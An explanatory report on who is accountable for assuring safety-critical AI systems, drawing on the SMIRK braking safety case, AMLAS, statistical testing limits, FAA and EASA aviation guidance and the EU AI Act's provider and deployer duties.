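# Who Is Accountable for AI Assurance: Developers, Operators and Certifying Organisations

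## Three assurance tasks and the organisations that can hold them

AI assurance is the work and evidence that justify confidence that an AI system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is most clearly needed where a mistake can injure or kill, as in aircraft, cars and hospitals. Engineers in those fields have long had to show that a machine is safe before anyone relies on it, and they have established practices for who shows what to whom. Systems that learn their behaviour from data fit those practices badly, and much of the difficulty is deciding which organisation is accountable for which part of the work.

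AI assurance involves three tasks. *Data adequacy* means checking whether training, test and input data are relevant, representative, accurate and current enough for the intended use. *Model validation* means showing that a trained model does its intended job under the conditions in which people will use it. *Operational monitoring* means collecting evidence of how the system performs once it is in service, and acting on that evidence.

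*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built in a driving simulator. When the radar picks up an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network (a model whose behaviour comes from training examples) classifies the camera image, and the car brakes if the result is "pedestrian". The paper includes a complete safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. Here the setting was a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. SMIRK can fail dangerously by missing a person. It can also brake hard for nothing, and the team judged that this too could kill, since the driver would have almost no chance to counteract it.

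SMIRK's makers insist that it must never be used in a real vehicle. But if a supplier trained a similar detector, a carmaker built it into a car, and a taxi company bought a thousand of the cars, six kinds of organisation would have some influence over the detector's safety.

| Party | What it does | In the taxi example | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs or trains the AI system | The carmaker | The design and the test results, but little of daily use |
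| Component supplier | Provides a part of the system | The firm that trains the detector | The training data, but not the finished car |
| Operator | Puts the system to use | The taxi company | Roads, weather and near misses, but not the inside of the model |
| Certifying organisation | Decides whether the system meets the requirements | A vehicle approval body | What the developer submits, plus its own tests |
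| Accreditation body | Checks that certifying organisations are competent and impartial | A national accreditation office | The approval body's staff and procedures, but not the car |
| Regulator | Sets binding rules and enforces them | A transport agency | Accident reports and whatever it can compel others to hand over |

Developer, operator and certifier are roles, and one organisation can hold several. A carmaker that runs its own taxis is both developer and operator, and in some industries the regulator does the certifying itself. An operator that retrains the model on its own data also becomes a developer, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, had asked the public where accountability should lie. One think tank answered that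 regulators should concentrate on operators, who make the most important decisions about how a system affects society. Others pointed to developers, who make the early choices and know things that nobody else knows. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable. Developers should tell operators what uses they intended, and operators should report back what happened.

### Doing a task, checking it and answering for it

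An organisation can hold a task by doing it, by checking it or by answering for it. In the taxi example, the supplier collects and labels the training images. The approval body may examine the records and a sample of the images as part of conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product fulfils specified requirements. If the labels are bad, the carmaker has to answer to the regulator for selling a car that depended on them. All three have a part in data adequacy, and each could easily assume that one of the others was making sure the data was adequate.

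The SMIRK project separated development from verification. Semcon led the development of the model with support from the research institute RISE, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, who had taken no part in the development, led the verification. But all three organisations belonged to one research consortium, and the project had no outside body with the authority to refuse the result, which a real product needs.

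"Answering for" also needs defining, because people use the word "responsible" in several senses at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. A party is causally responsible for an event if its conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring the event about, even if that conduct was only a minor cause. If a taxi hits someone at dusk, the supplier's bad labels, the carmaker's braking threshold and the taxi company's decision to drive at that hour may all be causes.

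Role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The same York group later developed a method for modelling accidents based on this concept. According to Porter and colleagues, a reasonably assigned duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the holder's other duties.

A party is legally responsible for an event if it can be punished or made to pay compensation for it. To establish negligence in common-law countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. A party is morally responsible if it caused the event, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. It is to blame only if it also fell short of the care it owed to other people.

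Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility. The law makes exceptions, and Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that it can hold a party vicariously responsible without any causal contribution of its own, as it does an employer for an employee. On this account, an AI system can have a task but no duties or liability, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. For example, a detector can have the task of spotting pedestrians, but people and organisations have the duty to make sure that it spots them.

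Accountability differs from all four. A party is accountable for a task if someone has the right to make it explain and justify what it did, and can impose consequences if the answer is poor. A certifying organisation may have to give such an account even if it hasn't caused anything. A role defines what an organisation must do, and accountability adds someone to whom it must show that it did so. Liability for damages arises only after harm, whereas a regulator can refuse to approve a car because the evidence is poor, before anyone gets hurt. A morally blameless organisation can still owe an account, and giving one may be how it establishes that it was blameless. According to Ryan and colleagues, a safety case sets out before an accident who must reduce which risk, and afterwards it can serve in court as evidence of due diligence.

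These assurance tasks depend on records that somebody decided to keep. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026), an opinion piece from the consultancy Synoptix, argues that nobody can assign accountability for a high-stakes system unless its builders provided for clear decision rights, auditable evidence and points of control that still work under stress.

### What changes when a system learns from data

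In conventional safety-critical software, labour is divided fairly cleanly. An engineer writes a requirement, a programmer writes code to satisfy it, a tester runs tests against both, and a certifying organisation can trace the hazard to the lines of code and back. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and described how machine learning breaks this traceability. A learning algorithm derives the rules that govern a system's behaviour from training data, instead of a programmer writing them, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

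SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can identify which of them implement "identify pedestrians within 80 metres". Whoever picks the training images therefore writes part of the specification, even if the contract doesn't say so. In the taxi example, the supplier picks them, though it is the party least involved in running the taxis and often has the least contact with the regulator.

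The requirements also become harder to write. A human driver knows what it means to notice a pedestrian, but for a model someone has to define it in numbers. The difference between what people intend and what the numbers measure is known as the "semantic gap". The SMIRK team, for example, counted a detection as correct only if the box that the network drew around a person overlapped sufficiently with the true outline. On the verification images, most of the false alarms that remained after filtering were detections of distant children whose boxes fitted badly. These counted as errors, although braking for the children would have been right. A certifying organisation that reads only the scores can judge a system too harshly or too leniently.

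### What evidence each task produces

The most detailed public method for dealing with this is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. Borg's team followed AMLAS throughout and needed 34 items of documentation, data and results for one pedestrian on one kind of road.

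The data stage covers data adequacy. The developer must write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, log how the team collected and processed it, and check the data against the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it on women too. Completeness is hard to achieve. For example, a detector for 43 road signs, tested at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, has 16,856 combinations to cover. Few developers can cover every combination, so they have to state which ones are missing and why that is tolerable.

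SMIRK's data came from eight simulated figures. All the children were boys and all the road workers were men, because the simulator's catalogue offered no others. Borg and colleagues compared the mix with Swedish accident statistics, in which adult women made up 31% of pedestrian deaths, and raised women's share to 37.5% to limit gender bias. That choice is defensible, but it affects whom the system protects best, so an operator in another country would need to know about it.

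Model validation draws mainly on the verification stage. The team must test the model on data that its developers have never seen, because developers who know the hard cases can tune the model to those cases without fixing the general weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence when more is at stake, up to having a separate organisation do the verification. The stage produces test results for each safety requirement and a log of how the team kept the test data separate.

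The independent test of SMIRK showed that the detector alone gave false alarms on 0.21% of images of objects within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. Adding a second network, which rejects images unlike the training data, cut that to 0.015%. It also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still inside the limit of 7%. SMIRK therefore passed by accepting more missed pedestrians in exchange for less needless braking. The verifiers could measure this trade-off, but the developers had set its terms. In simulated drives with the whole system, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the person in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

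AMLAS introduces monitoring at the deployment stage. The developer tests the finished system, records the errors that the model is likely to make and provides a response to each. The system must also check in service that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If a developer validated a pedestrian detector for daylight only, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it fades. The safety case must also include a claim that the system continues to meet its requirements in operation, but Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for the supporting evidence. AMLAS gives the most detail on what a developer can produce before release and the least on what an operator learns afterwards.

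### How many hours without a failure?

It would be simpler if enough testing before release made monitoring unnecessary. A short calculation shows when it can.

Suppose the carmaker wants to show, by test driving alone, that the detector fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The tester needs a t so long that a system at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives:

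t = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000 hours

One car driving day and night would need about three years and five months. A hundred cars would need twelve and a half days, which any carmaker could manage. One failure during the driving would raise the requirement to about 47,400 hours.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) presents both a classical and a Bayesian reading of the 95%. In the classical reading, it means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have passed the test at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit, but that claim requires a prior, a statement of how likely the various failure rates were before the test began.

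The sum also holds only if the failure rate stays constant, failures are independent, the test driving resembles the real driving, nobody changes the system, and the testers notice every failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break the first two conditions, though they still find such models useful as approximations. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong. He thinks the sum is still worth doing because it gives the best case, and a claim that fails even in the best case is too optimistic.

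Many safety claims would take too much testing to verify. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they matched the death rate on American roads, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. In aviation, supporting a bound of one accident in a billion hours would take three billion hours without an accident. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to confidence in such a figure.

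Jones, a software engineering researcher, calls the 400 years "just silly" because the estimate assumes only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars in daily use would already be in service. On Jones's argument, then, the evidence would come after release, and someone would have to collect it.

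Updates add to the problem because, strictly, each new version of the software restarts the count of hours. If the carmaker updates the detector every month, completing even the modest 30,000 hours between versions would take 41 cars driving nonstop. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that frequent updates to autonomous vehicles may make the necessary testing prohibitive or infeasible.

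Developers therefore lean on scenario testing, in which they put the car through dangerous situations of their own choosing. This can expose faults that would take years to turn up on the road, but not necessarily the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues recall an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such faults hardly makes anyone safer. Scenario results can support an estimate of the remaining risk only if the tester knows how often each scenario occurs in real use, and that information comes from operation. SMIRK's verification set illustrates the gap between testing and operation. At ten frames a second, its 208,884 images amount to less than six hours of video, though with far more pedestrians than in ordinary driving.

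The work before release is still necessary. Strigini concludes that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand. The developer's evidence on data and validation has to justify putting the first cars on the road, and the operator's evidence then has to show whether the initial confidence was warranted.

### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

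The operator holds much of the later evidence but usually has to rely on the developer to change the model, and the developer may not hear what happened. This can lead to a *responsibility gap*, in which it is difficult to hold developers and manufacturers responsible for harm their system contributed to, because many people built it and its behaviour was hard to predict. It can also create a *liability sink*, the human nearest to the system, such as a driver or a doctor, who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not have understood.

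Ryan and colleagues argue that leaving responsibility unclear exposes people to unfair blame and stops organisations learning from accidents. They reject the view, held by some, that the gap is useful because it spares individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Cockburn proposes that suppliers, developers and operators draw up explicit maps of responsibility that match who can actually change what.

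The daylight example from AMLAS shows how easily a map can go wrong. When the light fades, the car hands control back to the driver. This closes a hazard on paper, but Porter and colleagues use instant takeover of an automated vehicle as their example of a duty that nobody can realistically perform. If the handover comes a second before the collision, it does little except determine who is blamed.

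## Aviation rules that make the designer responsible for AI

Autopilots have flown aircraft for decades, so aviation authorities have long had to decide who is responsible for work that machines have taken over from people. They generally require the company that designs an aircraft or aircraft equipment to show that it is safe before it flies, and to remain responsible for the design afterwards.

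In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, explained how it meant to apply that rule to AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a regulation, and deals mainly with AI on board aircraft. An advisory committee had asked for it in 2022 because the industry had no agreed method for showing that such systems were safe.

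The FAA expects to keep its existing regulations. They require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures do not create an unacceptable hazard, but they do not prescribe how the system works internally. The FAA applied the same regulations when software first entered aircraft designs. However, the usual ways of producing the required evidence do not work for AI.

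### Why an AI system cannot be a copilot

One of the roadmap's seven principles is "Avoid Personification". The FAA wants people in aviation to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a human, mainly for reasons of responsibility.

Pilots are responsible for watching for other aircraft with their own eyes. If a camera system takes over that task, the FAA holds that responsibility for it shifts from the pilot to the system's designer. The designer must then set out which responsibilities stay with people and which requirements the system has to meet, a distinction that matters because only people can have responsibilities.

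The FAA insists that AI "is not accountable for anything" because, when the crew call the camera system a copilot, the duty seems to have passed from one crew member to another and nobody thinks of the designer. The designer and the maintainer are accountable, unless the law places the responsibility elsewhere. US flight rules, for example, make the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft, so the designer's responsibility for the camera system does not excuse a pilot who ignores its warnings.

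The FAA also worries that human-like language will lead pilots to expect automation to malfunction as a person would. Pilots need to understand how it malfunctions. A tired colleague may miss an aircraft but can be asked about it, while a neural network may miss one because the haze differs from the haze in its training images. The FAA therefore leaves AI out of crew resource management, the practices a crew use to share work and catch each other's mistakes, and avoids talking of "trust" in AI. It bases this on experience with cockpit automation and cites no study of how human-like language affects pilots. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on such a study, because software cannot justify itself to an authority or bear a penalty.

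The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to divide responsibility differently. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, it argues that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and always keep ultimate responsibility. It also demands systems that people can understand, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. The two demands depend on each other, because a pilot who kept ultimate responsibility for a network that nobody can explain would be the liability sink described in the previous section. The FAA's principle instead assigns responsibility for the network to the company that can change it.

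### Fixed models and models that keep learning

The FAA distinguishes two kinds of AI by whether the designer still controls the algorithm once it is in service. *Learned AI* is fixed when it leaves the designer, while *learning AI* keeps changing as it operates.

Learned AI fits the existing arrangement. The designer trains the camera network, freezes it, assures it and installs the same version in every aircraft. Before approval, the designer must consider the whole range of conditions the system will meet during its life. After approval, monitoring belongs to the FAA's "continuous operational safety" programme, which is already used to find and correct problems in aircraft in service. The designer may record data from those aircraft's flights and train a better network, but must assure each new version as well. An airline that retrained the network itself would take on the designer's work.

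The designer must assure each new version of a network before releasing it, which limits how fast the network can improve. Data from service can quickly reveal a weakness and show how urgent the repair is, but the repair must still wait for that assurance. The FAA acknowledges this conflict and wants future methods to require evidence in proportion to the change, but it had no such method to offer in 2024.

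These rules do not fit AI that keeps learning in service. If each aircraft's network adapted to its own routes, two aircraft of the same type would soon carry different networks, and the designer would have tested neither. Since nobody could qualify every version, the FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning process or take place during operation. It suggests this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. A system could also learn something inaccurate and become less safe than it was on delivery. The FAA gave such systems low priority and expected research on them to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

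Excluding adaptive systems also protects the principle of designer responsibility. Holding the designer responsible is fair because the designer decided how the system behaves. That would be only partly true of a network that had kept learning from an airline's own flights. The airline would have become a kind of developer without choosing any of the changes.

### Assurance levels and the broken chain of requirements

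How much evidence a designer must produce depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Engineers assess the effect of each failure and assign the function a *design assurance level* (DAL). Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more rigorous development and checking. The standard also varies with the type of flying. The FAA thinks level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, because people accept more risk there than on a scheduled passenger flight. It wants designers to begin with functions whose failure would be minor, and to move to more critical ones as they and the FAA gain experience.

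For conventional software, much of the rigour comes from traceability, which in aviation starts with the whole aircraft. If an aircraft must warn its crew of nearby traffic in time to avoid it, engineers use that need to derive a requirement for the camera system, such as the distance at which it must detect another aircraft. They then use the camera requirement to derive the requirements for the image software and its code.

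The chain breaks at the trained network, where, according to the FAA, the learned implementation replaces the lower-level requirements. The designer can still trace the code that runs the network to the network's definition. This tracing shows that the computer runs the network as trained, but not that the trained network does what the aircraft needs.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to a loss of determinism. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assumes that the same input always produces the same output, and the paper argues that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. That is an overstatement for fixed networks, which the FAA classes as deterministic. A fixed network can always return the same answer for the same image and still be wrong about the next one. The paper makes a stronger case when it quotes an earlier European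 study, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Tests can show how often the network detects aircraft, but no chain of requirements shows why it should detect a particular one.

Failure analysis is also harder. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences, but the FAA notes that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance. The agency proposes extensive stress testing of the component, followed by tests of the system and of the whole aircraft.

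The FAA is also exploring, with NASA, a way to organise the evidence around three "Overarching Properties". *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want, *correctness* means that the system does what the specification describes, and *innocuity* means that anything else it does is acceptably harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the greatest challenge for AI. Testing is well suited to showing that a network detects aircraft in known conditions, but much less suited to showing that it does nothing harmful in conditions nobody thought to test.

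The same general rule about intended function also covers whether the data is adequate. The FAA's example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others because of its training data. The designer has to show that the system works for the entire community of pilots. The FAA treats this as a safety matter, although it excludes the wider ethics of AI from the roadmap.

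### When AI writes the evidence or reviews it

Companies can also use AI to produce the documents with which they seek approval. The FAA warns that such material can be inaccurate, misleading or entirely false, and holds companies responsible for their products, for their compliance and for demonstrating it, however they created the evidence. The FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants (the organisations seeking approval, usually the designers) to disclose any use of AI early, in documents as well as in aircraft. It also intended to take part directly in AI projects because they were novel, whereas it delegates much ordinary certification work to people outside the agency, including staff at manufacturers such as Boeing.

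The FAA thinks AI may be able to automate the review of compliance reports, including system safety assessments, in the longer term. No one can read and remember everything about a modern aircraft's design, so safety depends on a team of experts who each know part of it. A language model (an AI system that processes and generates text) might one day read all the material and point out gaps and contradictions. The FAA calls this an important area for research but has set no date for it. The same item in its research plan proposes using language models to generate the reports, so the same kind of model could both write and review them.

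The rule about evidence makes the company responsible for a false report. It leaves open who is responsible if an authority uses AI to review the report and misses the error. The AI cannot be responsible under the FAA's principle, so it would have to be the authority or the staff who relied on the AI.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA wrote this test for tools used by approved organisations, not by authorities, but it is useful here too. Under this test, an AI reviewer that suggests possible gaps to engineers who still read the full report would need little formal approval.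 If the engineers read only the passages it flagged, they would be relying on it for the rest of the report. A later section covers how well AI does this kind of checking.

### What EASA proposes

EASA moved closer to binding rules in November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of draft rule changes issued for comment. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, which the next section covers.

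EASA sorts AI by how much authority people give it. EASA describes four levels:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.
- Level 1 systems assist a person who still decides.
- Level 2 systems decide and act under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, the November draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA avoids this kind of language. The term does not necessarily shift responsibility, but it can encourage the confusion that the FAA describes, because teammates normally share the blame.

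Halldale quotes EASA as requiring organisations to define each system's *operational domain*, the conditions in which it will work, and to ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent them. Organisations must also be able to trace the data, control its quality and keep the data sets independent of one another. Once the system is in use, they must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for oversight and investigations. The draft forbids continuous or online learning in certified environments, but a developer may retrain a model offline and introduce the update through a controlled, documented change process. EASA also sets an initial limit on how critical AI's functions may be.

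The duty to cover the whole operational domain gets much harder to meet as the number of parameters grows. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) examines EASA's Concept Paper, the non-binding guidance that preceded the draft rules. EASA asks applicants for evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into cells and checking the data in each. If an applicant describes the conditions by four parameters, such as distance, altitude, visibility and sun angle, and splits each into five bands, there are 5⁴ = 625 cells. With twelve parameters there are 5¹², or about 244 million. Leaving out a parameter makes the task more manageable but hides any gap that the parameter would have revealed.

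In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and, as EASA (2026) announced, to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters, EASA admits that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. Because the designer cannot show which requirement produced an output, the declared operational domain serves as a "proxy" for traceability. The designer can use it to show that the output arose in conditions for which they had assured the system.

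Under the idea of *net safety benefit* in Issue 3, EASA may lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a related provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. This could reward useful systems, but it also makes in-service data more valuable to the applicant, because good results could reduce the evidence needed elsewhere.

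Issue 3 introduces "delegated oversight" at Level 3, where an independent technical system emulates a watchful human. By the FAA's reasoning, the designer of that system would be responsible for it too. EASA has not settled the matter, and the questions it recommends to other authorities include who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

The FAA's roadmap and EASA's public descriptions together suggest the following division of work.

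| Task | Applicant | Operator | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data adequacy | Defines the operating conditions and shows that the data represent them | No separate duty set out | Asks how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the data |
| Model validation | Tests the component, the system and the aircraft, and assures each new version | No separate duty set out | Agrees on criteria for the project and examines the evidence |
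| Operational monitoring | Plans for changes in performance and corrects faults | Probably collects data and reports problems, but the division is unsettled | Oversees safety in service and asks how others detect problems |

The operator's column has few entries partly because EASA assigns many duties to "organisations" in general. A second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation rules, which apply to particular kinds of organisation. EASA's plan for the work lists rules for air traffic services, aerodromes, pilots' licences and ground handling among those affected. Until those links exist, the November draft is less precise about who has each duty than about the duties themselves.

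The gap in guidance is widest after a system is approved. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of the literature and standards from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, found that practical guidance for the operating phase remains vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

Much of this remains unfinished. The second EASA proposal was due in 2026, but EASA left it out of its September list of recent work. Comments on Issue 3 closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called it a proposal. The FAA's timetable is also overdue for an update. The FAA planned drafts of two policy documents for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but it is unclear whether it has issued them. It gave no date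 for advisory circulars, which would describe accepted ways to comply.

Both authorities expect to rely on industry standards, and the main one for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324, is also late. It comes from a joint committee on AI that two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have run since 2019. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

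The forthcoming standard will cover only part of the field. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented applies to fixed models trained on labelled examples, up to assurance level C, so a designer could not use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security. The committee treats safety in machine learning largely as reaching performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error. Somebody has to choose those thresholds, as the SMIRK team did, and in aviation the applicant would have to defend the choice.

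For now, applicants and authorities settle the criteria project by project. The FAA records them in issue papers and then in special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. EASA has applied its first two concept papers in the same way, so guidance that is not generally binding can become binding on an individual applicant. A company that wants to put AI into an aircraft knows that it will be responsible, but has to negotiate what evidence will be enough.

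### When a supplier trained the model

Making the designer responsible is easiest to defend when one company trains the neural network, builds the system and controls every update. But a specialist firm might train the neural network that processes camera images, an avionics company might build it into a detection system, and an aircraft manufacturer might install that system. The FAA holds both the system designer and the AI developer responsible for meeting the requirements, but does not specify how they should divide the work.

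A manufacturer that buys conventional software can give the supplier written requirements and trace the code to them, which lets it check work it did not do itself. With a neural network, much of the evidence is in the training data and training records, which the supplier may regard as trade secrets. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE would help to define what the supplier delivers. It groups the models and the data processing needed to run them into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assure as a single unit. But defining the product clearly does not give the manufacturer access to the data used to train it.

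Without that access, the buyer can only test the network from outside. The FAA would like the industry to write a standard for such black-box validation, but expects it to suit only some learned AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. In effect, applicants that can find out less about a model are restricted to using it for less critical functions.

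There is still a good case for holding the designer responsible, because the designer chooses the supplier and knows what the aircraft needs, whereas the supplier may not know where its network will be used. A designer who has to produce the evidence also has a strong reason to require it in the supplier's contract. This approach works less well when the designer has little bargaining power. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers gains little by opening its training data to one avionics firm. The designer would then be responsible for data it could neither collect nor check, and the duty would fail Porter and colleagues' test that its holder must be able to carry it out. The designer can avoid this by not using the model for a critical function. If the FAA's rule leads companies to that decision, it has served its purpose, even though it has not made the supplier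 more open.

### When the operator changes the conditions of use

Suppose the designer trained the camera network mostly on flights around the Mediterranean, and an airline starts using the aircraft in northern Norway in winter. If the approval excluded snow-covered ground, the airline should answer for flying outside the approved conditions. If the approval allowed flights there but the designer had never considered snow, the designer has failed to cover the conditions that the system would meet during its life. A precise operational domain therefore helps divide responsibility between designer and operator, as well as guiding the tests.

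It helps less when conditions change without anyone deciding to change them. More drones may appear near an airport, or haze may become more common on a route, until the images no longer resemble the training data. The FAA would handle such changes through the same safety programme it uses for conventional systems. That is reasonable once somebody has noticed the change, but a network may give no sign that anything is wrong. The European Cockpit Association warns in Halldale that AI systems at the limits of their operational domain may stop giving answers or produce made-up ones without alerting the user.

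A technical safeguard called *runtime assurance* can catch some of these cases. A monitor checks a system's output against a preset limit, and a simpler backup can take over. The FAA is interested in this approach, but it also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the main system. The usual reason would be that the backup does less. For example, a backup for the camera system might warn of every unidentified object, which would be safe for a few minutes but useless for a whole flight.

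Slow changes call for *drift monitoring*, which *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes as comparing a model's inputs and outputs in service with the baseline from training. The airline has the data from its flights and the designer has the baseline, so neither can make the comparison alone. If the designer is to remain responsible for the network in service, it needs the airline's data, and the airline needs to know which changes matter.

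The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that data generated by pilots should be used only with their collective consent, and that manufacturers should not exploit it commercially. It fears that the data could otherwise be used to punish pilots. The concern is legitimate, since people report mistakes less freely when they could lose their job for it. But the same data may be the only evidence that a network has begun to miss aircraft, in which case the designer could not correct the fault without it.

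## The EU AI Act: duties of providers, deployers and notified bodies

Aviation rules set out in detail what the designer must show, but contain much less about the airline. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in most fields, gives duties to both the developer, which it calls the *provider*, and the operator, which it calls the *deployer*. For some systems, a *notified body*, a certifying organisation designated by a member state, must also check the provider's work before the system goes on sale.

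The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, because the European Commission must build the Act's requirements into the separate rules for those vehicles. It applies directly to many other "high-risk" systems. This section uses two invented examples of these, a scan reader that looks for bleeding in head scans and tells emergency doctors which patient to see first, and a hiring tool that ranks job applications.

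### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product requires an outside body to assess it. The scan reader is high-risk because the Medical Devices Regulation requires such an assessment for software of this kind. The hiring tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists employment among other sensitive uses, such as biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Software that ranks applicants would be very unlikely to qualify for this exception.

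None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the provider sells one unit of the scan reader before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption spares providers from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to release early and to put off needed redesigns.

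### What the provider must do

Article 10 covers data adequacy. As consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting of use. The provider must document where the data came from, how people labelled it and what the provider assumes it measures, and must look for biases and gaps. If every training scan came from two university hospitals with new scanners, the provider would have to show that the scans also represent patients and machines in small rural hospitals, or exclude those hospitals from the intended use.

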